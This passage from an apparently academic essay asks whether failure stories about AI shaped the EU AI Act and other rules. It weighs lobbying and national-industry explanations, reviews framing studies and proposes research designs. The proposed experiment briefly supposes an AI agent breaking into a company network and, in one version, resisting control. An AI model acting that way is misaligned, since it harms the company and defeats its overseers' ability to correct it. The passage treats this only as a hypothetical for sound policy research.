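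Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributes the late-2022 decision to postpone detailed rules to similar pressure from Google and Microsoft. The same campaign group's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) reports that corporate interests accounted for 66 per cent of the meetings about AI held by members of Parliament that year, and 86 per cent of those held by senior Commission officials. These figures measure access, not influence. Parliament heard mainly from companies but still adopted duties that many of them had opposed.

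France's position offers better evidence. As chair in 2022 it proposed broad duties, and by late 2023 it wanted fewer. In between, the French company Mistral began building general-purpose models, and President Macron openly sought exemptions for open-source developers like it. A chair drafts compromises for all the member states, so the 2022 text may not have reflected France's own wishes. But the change is much easier to explain by national industry than by fear of AI, which had grown in the meantime.

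If a failure story affected the rules, it most likely affected the stricter tier for systemic risk. Fear of catastrophe would help explain that tier's requirements for attack-testing and incident reports, while the basic duties on documentation and copyright can be justified without it. The timing doesn't settle the question. Parliament had proposed risk assessments five months before governments at Bletchley agreed on the phrase about "alignment with human intent" that ended up in recital 110, but negotiators settled the final tiers a month after Bletchley. The tier also suited the French and German governments, because a threshold that caught only the largest models would spare smaller European developers. Either a fear of powerful AI or a wish to protect local companies could have produced the same article.

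### Research that finds stories do matter

Some scholars nevertheless hold that stories influence laws, spending decisions and institutions. Ulnicane (2022) takes this view in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, building on Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who described policy frames as stories about what needs fixing and how to fix it. Ulnicane found two frames in AI policy documents. One presents AI as a source of growth and national competitiveness, and the other as a solution to problems such as disease and climate change. Governments often use both without saying whether the two aims are compatible.

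That silence matters for the prediction test. Ulnicane draws on the political theorist Carol Bacchi, who argued that the way people frame a problem affects what they can think of doing about it. A story could therefore influence law by keeping an option off the agenda, which the test would miss because it scores only the rules that governments adopted. Ulnicane's study doesn't measure this influence either. Its documents can show which frames governments used and what they left unsaid, but the claim that frames affect law comes from the theory.

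An earlier study is more useful for prediction because it identified a diagnosis and a remedy before most of the rules existed. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues read 49 documents from the EU and the United States, published from 2016 to 2018 by governments, think tanks, consultancies and others. The documents described the problem as a small group of large companies neglecting society's needs, and proposed a more active state and more public involvement. They were vague about how to stop powerful interests from capturing that process.

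Later events only partly fit this diagnosis. The EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022 to limit the power of large online platforms, though it is not an AI law. In the United States, very few federal AI documents mention power centralisation. Policymakers in both places could have used the same frame, so something else must explain the difference.

Bucher and colleagues read 22 European strategies and interviewed three policy experts who had worked on several of them. One of the researchers also took part in three drafting committees over six months. The interviews and committee work gave them evidence that the storytelling was deliberate, which the documents alone could not provide. Advisers described choosing language simple enough for journalists and precise enough for experts, and one wanted to calm media "hysteria" about AI.

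The interviews also suggest a rival explanation. One adviser recalled a country where "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric" about the fear of missing an industrial revolution. A president who controls a strategy's language probably also has a say in the budget and the laws. The story and the policy would then match because the same person chose both.

Bucher and colleagues say they do not trace effects on anyone's behaviour. They used the interviews and committee work as background for interpreting the texts, and suggest that later research could check whether different emotional framings go with different investments or regulations. Their study can show that drafters try to persuade, but not that different wording would have led to a different rule.

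Oldenburg and Papyshev make the stronger claim that stories about AI risk narrow the options governments consider. They say that scholars who study present harms, such as bias, informed the AI Act. That is plausible, but their analysis covers three manifestos and does not trace the influence of any of them on a draft law. They also summarise a study of 302 responses to the draft act, which found that groups framed their concerns in different and often conflicting ways. Legislators therefore had many stories to choose from, and a theory of influence has to explain why some succeeded.

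### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would keep the researcher from picking the cases. It could use every national AI strategy on a public list, such as the OECD's, and every binding AI rule that each country adopted in the five years after its strategy. Countries that adopted none would stay in the sample. One team would code the failure stories without seeing the rules, and another would code the rules with the recitals removed.

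The main measure would be the share of type X stories followed by a type X rule, minus the share of other stories followed by one. In the table above, misuse rules followed all four misuse stories and two of the four others, a difference of 50 percentage points. With so few cases, changing the type of a single rule would change that figure by 25 points.

A large enough sample may not exist. If the true shares were 60 and 40 per cent, researchers would need nearly 100 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Faveri and Bhasin had only 74 national strategies to code, and the EU's members share one AI Act, so their rules are not independent cases. Adding American states would help less than it seems, because several copy one another's bills.

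Researchers could also study drafting histories. Council drafts of the AI Act show additions in bold and deletions struck through, so a researcher could date when each duty, and the reason given for it, first appeared. If the reasons usually came first, that would strengthen the case that the stories caused the rules. Text-matching software could help find wording copied from older laws or lobbyists' papers, and the researcher could note which changes followed a shock. Articles in one law are not independent cases, so the study would need several laws from different legislatures.

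Even a perfect record of drafts would not show whether the story or a hidden motive came first, but an experiment could help. Researchers could recruit officials who draft legislation and give them all the same facts about an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's network. One group would read an account in which a criminal user is at fault, another an account in which poor testing is at fault, and a third an account in which the agent resists control. Each official would then divide a fixed budget among criminal enforcement, product testing and research on control.

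Carro and Lagnado have already shown that such changes affect whom lay people blame. If officials' budgets barely changed, it would be hard to argue that stories influence how rules are drafted. If the budgets did change, researchers could go back to the drafting records and look for the same effect where lobbyists, lawyers and deadlines also influenced the rules.
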